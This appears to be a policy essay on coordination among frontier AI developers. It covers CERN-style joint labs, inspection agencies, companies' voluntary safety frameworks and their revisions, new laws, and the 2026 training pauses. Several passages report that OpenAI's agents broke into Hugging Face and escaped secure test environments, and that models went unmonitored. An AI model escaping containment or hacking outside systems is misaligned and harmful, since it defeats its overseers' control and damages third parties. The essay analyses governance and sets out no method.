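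Brundage doesn't explain how companies would make money from technology they had developed together, which he calls a key question and leaves to his readers. For a company that earns its money by selling access to its models, this may be the most important term of the agreement. He is also unsure what to do about military uses, and expects companies would need special permission under antitrust law. He accepts that his plan might fail like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. His essay makes the idea more concrete but doesn't finish the plan he says is missing.

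### Hassabis and the case for inspectors

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the idea's best-known supporter at a leading developer. He has said the world will need "a CERN for AGI", but only "at some point in the future", and he described its purpose as coordinating safety research. Google could support that without giving up any model it is building now. Hassabis has also called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which suggests he doesn't think joint research would be enough.

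The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. Some critics of the CERN idea think a similar agency for AI would do far more for safety, because the field lacks enforcement rather than research. A new laboratory couldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous model. Merging fierce competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic would also be much harder than setting up an agency to inspect them.

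This is a strong argument about what developers would accept, because a company can let inspectors in and stay in business but would lose its independence in a full merger. Altman has also called for a body like the IAEA. But governments would first have to agree on limits for the inspectors to enforce, and developers would still have a reason to race up to those limits.

Inspectors would also need reliable tests. Brundage points out that outsiders need ways to check whether a model is safe without making it easier to steal. A joint laboratory could work on that problem, so the two institutions could help each other. But if governments can build only one soon, an inspectorate has a better chance of changing what a leading company does, because its findings could have consequences for the company.

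### How Europe's CERN for AI became a plan to catch up

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who called for worldwide cooperation on a project of CERN's scale that would share its results globally. European researchers later used the idea to argue for a stronger European science base. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission.

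In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a "virtual institute" that links existing research centres across Europe. Its core was €107 million in research grants. According to Science|Business, a Commission director said the aim was to outpace the United States and China, which she thought had no strategy for using AI in science.

Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words". They say CERN succeeded partly because a treaty guarantees its funding for decades, it takes no private money, and it brings people together in one place. RAISE is mostly grants to researchers who stay where they are.

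In February 2026 the Commission also opened a competition to train a more powerful model. *Turning strategy into action* (European Commission, 2026) presents the competition as a way to develop "sovereign" European AI. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs them.

In July the EU invited bids to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU offered €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion had actually been committed, and the chips would still be American. CFG reports that OpenAI was already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips in early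 2025.

The nearest thing to a joint European frontier lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched with the European Commission on December 2, 2026. It combines public computing power with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. CFG had estimated that a full CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion in its first three years.

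EFAI is a non-profit, but its backers want Europe to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. At the same Paris summit, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies promised to speed up AI development in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that their goal is to "win the AI race". President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that Europeans "can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

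The seven countries are cooperating so that they can compete with everyone else. CERN's founders similarly hoped that pooling resources would let Europe rival American and Soviet science. But cooperation was easier in particle physics than it is in AI, because a discovery in particle physics is useful to physicists everywhere, while a better European chatbot takes customers from OpenAI.

CFG gives a reasonable defence of the European plan. Countries that depend on foreign AI risk theft of their data, sudden restrictions and bad terms of trade. They also find it hard to regulate an industry based almost entirely abroad. A public lab could concentrate on making models reliable because it would not face the commercial pressure to "release or perish". CFG also thinks DeepSeek's success with relatively modest resources shows that newcomers still have a chance.

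These are good reasons for Europe to build a lab, but they give leading developers little reason to slow down. Those developers can ignore the European lab while it is behind, and if it catches up, they have another competitor. The lab's protection from commercial pressure might also not last, since CFG supports handing successful projects to private investors once the investors are ready to take over. The lab would help more if it found a better way to make models reliable and published it, because other developers could then use the method without falling behind.

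### What would persuade a leading developer to join?

Mistral is the AI developer most closely involved in these European efforts. Constantin (2026) reports in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* that Mistral signed a statement of intent with CERN itself in October 2026 to build such a model. But Mistral has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals, and building a physics model doesn't require it to slow its other work. Altman, who has raised the idea of merging the leading labs' work, doesn't want OpenAI to lose ground in the meantime.

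Money alone would not bring such companies in. €35 billion, or about $40 billion at the exchange rate in McNeil's report, would buy about 8% of OpenAI at its 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, and would leave nothing for chips or salaries. A public project would therefore have to let companies keep much of their business and set clear rules about who could sell what the members developed together.

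Governments can make joint work lawful, require rivals to join at the same time and restrict frontier training outside the project, none of which a rich company can buy. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would have to provide much of this. The organizers of a European project couldn't guarantee to OpenAI that Anthropic and Google would hold back too. Brundage also wants the United States involved from early on.

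Brundage suggests a smaller step that companies might find attractive. They could share a highly secure data centre, with a government providing power and guards, while each kept its own chips. They would save money and protect their models better without revealing them to each other. This wouldn't slow anyone down by itself, but it would give the companies a place to begin pooling computing power. The project would start to change the race when a leading company contributed chips it could have used to train its own next model.

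## Have safety commitments held when they became costly?

Developers have kept their projects separate, but most have promised governments and the public to take certain precautions. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model exceeds a limit. These promises were easy to keep while every model was well below the limits. Since then, models have become more dangerous, competition has intensified, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their policies to account for what their rivals do.

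### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

They made eight promises. They would have staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in new models, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run the model). They would also reward people who reported flaws, help the public recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

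A company that broke a promise faced no penalty. Some of the promises called for outside oversight but, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time, did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. None of the promises set a level of danger at which a company had to stop.

Sixteen companies, including most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework defining which risks it considered intolerable, and to give details before a summit in France in early 2025. Each also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds, as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

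Keeping that promise could be very expensive, because a company might have to abandon its best product. But each company chose its own thresholds, and again there was no penalty for breaking the agreement. More companies signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, never published a framework.

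### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They scored the 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

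Companies did best on promises that also helped their business. All 16 described what their models can do, which also advertises them. But the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a US government institute test their models directly.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published proof. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and some of the 11 develop few models of their own. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

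A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies with the best scores had mostly promised to do what they were doing anyway.

### How much the frameworks require

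Vague promises are easier to keep. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored what companies commit to do in 12 published frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

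Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises | Strength of its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The low scores on the right don't mean that companies broke their promises. SaferAI's standard is deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built over decades. But a framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by borrowing from existing frameworks.

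The frameworks are weak on points that would matter if a pause became expensive. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision. A company under commercial pressure could fully comply with such a policy and still release almost anything.

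### From policy to practice

xAI had committed itself to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.

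On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make biological weapons, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the main danger was many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk. This may well be right, and Anthropic did introduce costly protections. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed its standard because it had learned something or because it was about to miss its own target.

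In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI required safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "Critical", even during development, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might already be Critical. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI took this costly step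 only after the breach. A framework that depends on a company recognising a dangerous model gives little protection if the company misjudges the model.

A safety commitment also needs people to carry it out. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

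### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

A conditional commitment binds a developer only while its rivals follow similar standards. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

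OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can achieve less when a rival is careless. This is convincing for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help them. But an OpenAI model that escaped human control would add a new danger, however careless other developers had been. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards against that danger, but its own leaders make the final decision.

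The clause drew criticism soon after OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI can drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Any company with a similar clause can do the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

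The clause could also have a good effect, because a rival that wants OpenAI to remain careful has a reason not to give it an excuse to relax its safeguards. But this works only if the rival cares about them, and a company trying to catch up may welcome anything that lowers the industry's standards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

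Anthropic dropped a safety commitment on February 24, 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

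Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones. The first two rows below concern models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
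| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to be careful if all its relevant competitors are, as a player in an assurance game would. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every one of them, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. The table also omits the most dangerous situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

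In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

How much was lost when Anthropic gave up its promise depends on which game the developers are in. The promise would not have slowed rivals in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it could have encouraged them to be careful too. Now that Anthropic's caution depends on theirs, each company in an assurance game may wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's worry about careless rivals is reasonable, but it gave up the promise before that worry had come true, so nobody learned whether rivals would have responded to a pause.

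The new policy also has stronger rules on disclosure. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. These rules make it harder to hide a danger, but they don't require Anthropic to stop if it finds one.

A company can also slow down without having promised to. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

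### What changed when promises became law

The federal government still relies on voluntary promises, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, but two states and the EU have created legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

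Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while a $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue. California's fines are probably far too small to outweigh the gain from racing, though a violation could also damage a company's reputation or help people who sue it. The laws have more effect on what a developer expects its rivals to do, because they apply to those rivals too.

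Legal requirements have also changed what companies write. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its voluntary Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. This document covers the risk again, as harmful manipulation, because the EU's Code requires developers to consider it. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it.

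In the same document, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first adds enough safeguards. This is firmer than much of the language Stelling and colleagues criticised. But OpenAI still largely decides what is acceptable, and neither California nor New York sets a level of danger at which every company must stop.

Making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less in them. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one document for legal compliance and another for voluntary policy. OpenAI says its voluntary policy covers practices beyond what the law requires. If regulators can enforce only the legal document, a company can still rewrite its more ambitious promises when they become inconvenient.

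### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental rules that every member had to adopt. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel members for ignoring the rules.

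In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The programme may not have caused the difference, because dirtier companies were more likely to join, but the study provides no evidence that joining made companies improve faster. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions, since a poor performer can join to improve its reputation and change very little. The trade association that ran the programme later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

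American nuclear operators did much better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experts to inspect each plant about every two years and gives it a rating. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of the other operators. A bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, and INPO can appeal to a company's directors or to the federal regulator, which can close a plant.

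INPO used this influence against Philadelphia Electric. In 1987, the regulator shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leadership a scathing assessment of its management, and the top two executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

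AI developers also have reason to fear each other's accidents, and the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could copy INPO's inspections and ratings. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. A developer that withdraws a model after a bad inspection could lose many customers within weeks. An AI version of INPO would therefore need stronger sanctions than the original, or a way to make every developer stop at the same level of danger.

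## Why did some developers slow down in 2026?

OpenAI stopped parts of its training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents with its own agents, and those accidents explain the pauses better than any new view of the competition does. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because the company says no incident caused it. Both companies kept releasing stronger models during those months, and Google, Meta and SpaceX are not publicly known to have stopped any training.

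### July and August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Late that month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

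Some of the signatories run the research they were worried about. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This kind of public agreement matters most in an assurance game. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

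The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that within days, critics called the letter naive about China and complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The signatories had already answered the second complaint by saying that no company could risk stopping alone.

OpenAI soon stopped some work unilaterally. On August 7, it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused part of its work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI announced broader measures on August 18. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold. Smaller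 training runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI also disabled an internal prototype that had taken part in the break-in.

On September 3, just 16 days after that announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### September and October

Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that on September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The same day,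 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The model was more powerful than Astra, which OpenAI had released five days earlier.

Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, September 12, 2026).

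That day, the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had come to think that spending on safety was not enough, and that capabilities had to grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman called Amodei's commitment to outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But neither announced that day that a training run would stop.

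On September 20, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's August security upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused training again. On October 23, it said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

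On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company could meet these deadlines without slowing its training.

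### The essays of November 30

On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

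Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of its next frontier model. It continued its other research and development and moved some technical staff to work on safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can still study the new model or use it for safety research during that time. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the commitment and thinks even this short wait would help prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts to improve the next. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

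Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and reports that they think every frontier lab should make the same commitment. But OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the pause its leaders pointed to was September's.

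According to Reece, they write about sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and clearly want Anthropic to share its models' figures too. Sharing these figures before release could make pacing easier, because each company could see roughly how far its rivals had got, as pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### What did not slow down

The leading companies released several new models while calling for a slower pace, so customers would not have noticed a slowdown. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in an October ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger version of OpenAI's model. These models came mostly from earlier training, however, so a training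 run that Anthropic postponed in November would affect what it can sell in 2027.

Google's leaders supported pacing in public. But in an interview published the day before the two essays, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow this use of AI.

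Musk endorsed pacing on September 12 without committing SpaceX to anything specific. Meta's head was not among the four who endorsed it that day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter. Google, Meta and SpaceX have all accepted the White House deadline for hiring outside auditors, which is the clearest step they share with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much time did Anthropic's measures buy?

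The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures the day after Amodei's essay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period has a much larger effect if a company keeps to it throughout the coming acceleration in AI progress. The group estimated how long such a waiting period would postpone two milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

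| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a 42-day delay partly because the delay happens once, while the wait applies again to every new model. The delay also holds up only one of the ways Anthropic improves its AI. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn in the meantime. By the group's estimate, this other work makes up for 39 or 40 of the 42 days.

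A waiting period instead delays researchers' use of each new model, which would be their best tool. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each new model doubles the speed of research and the wait is 14 days. With the old model, researchers do in those 14 days what they could have done in 7 with the new one, so they lose a week. Over four models, they would lose four weeks. The loss also grows as AI does more of the research, which is probably why the second milestone is delayed more than the first.

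The figures for waiting periods are probably too high for what Anthropic has promised. It has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier, so smaller updates might not count. For the 60–90 day wait, the group generously assumed the rule would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027. All the estimates are medians of wide ranges. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, a rival could reach either milestone first, and the world would gain less time.

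AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days hardly meets that definition. But Amodei's stated purpose was to secure and align the next model, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if later models arrive almost on schedule.

The estimate also makes it harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic can make up most of the lost ground through other research, its technical lead will shrink by much less than six weeks. It could still lose sales if its next product is six weeks late, and the researchers it moved to safeguards are no longer improving capabilities. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is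 Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) considers the staff transfer one of several sacrifices that people have overlooked because they focused on the delay.

### Accidents and OpenAI's own rules

Accidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments behind the August measures, and the September pause came within days of another escape. The type of work OpenAI paused also supports this explanation. It was reinforcement learning, in which agents practise tasks in closed computer environments, and OpenAI had just learned that its agents could escape from them. It used the pauses to make the environments more secure.

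There was also evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards for such a model even during development, so carrying on as before might have broken OpenAI's own policy. This is one of the few cases where a safety framework seems to have contributed to a costly action, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

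OpenAI announced its August pause more than three weeks before the four leaders endorsed pacing, so their endorsements can't have caused it. They could have caused the September pause, but OpenAI had already paused after a similar accident, so it would probably have done so again without the endorsements.

Anthropic's delay fits this explanation less well, because Amodei says the company acted "proactively" and had no credible concern that a safety or security incident had occurred. But OpenAI's agents had escaped twice in one summer, which gave Anthropic reason to think its own next model would be harder to contain than it had assumed. Such evidence lowers the expected payoff from racing, whatever a company believes about its rivals.

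### Pressure from staff

Employees had also been pressing for caution before both companies acted. The letter came out shortly before OpenAI's August measures, and Coxon resigned four days before the September endorsements. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links Altman's new caution to resignations and viral warnings from former researchers, and to disclosures about escaped agents.

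A company that loses its best researchers falls behind, so their objections can discourage it from racing. Anthropic's Race to the Top relies on a similar incentive. But staff pressure is hard to separate from management's views, because the chief scientist signed the letter and then published his own warning. Staff pressure probably did more to bring about the September statements than the August pause, for which OpenAI had more immediate reasons. It may also have contributed to Anthropic's delay, since Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he had resigned more than two months earlier.

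### Elections, chips and public image

Fear of regulation would also explain why so many companies changed their tone at once. In September the midterm elections were less than two months away, and members of Congress had realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. He had already been threatening Senate action when OpenAI announced its August pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

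The White House was pushing against a slowdown. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. A company that only wanted to please the administration would have had little reason to call for a slowdown.

The election itself is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay, because Amodei announced the delay 27 days after the vote. But the threat of new laws remained. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

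A shortage of chips might have made a pause convenient. By September 11, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that aren't training a model can serve customers, so OpenAI may have given up less by pausing in September than it would have when demand was lower. This shortage can't explain the August pause, because OpenAI hadn't yet released Astra. Anthropic wasn't short of money. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), but even that much money couldn't immediately produce more chips.

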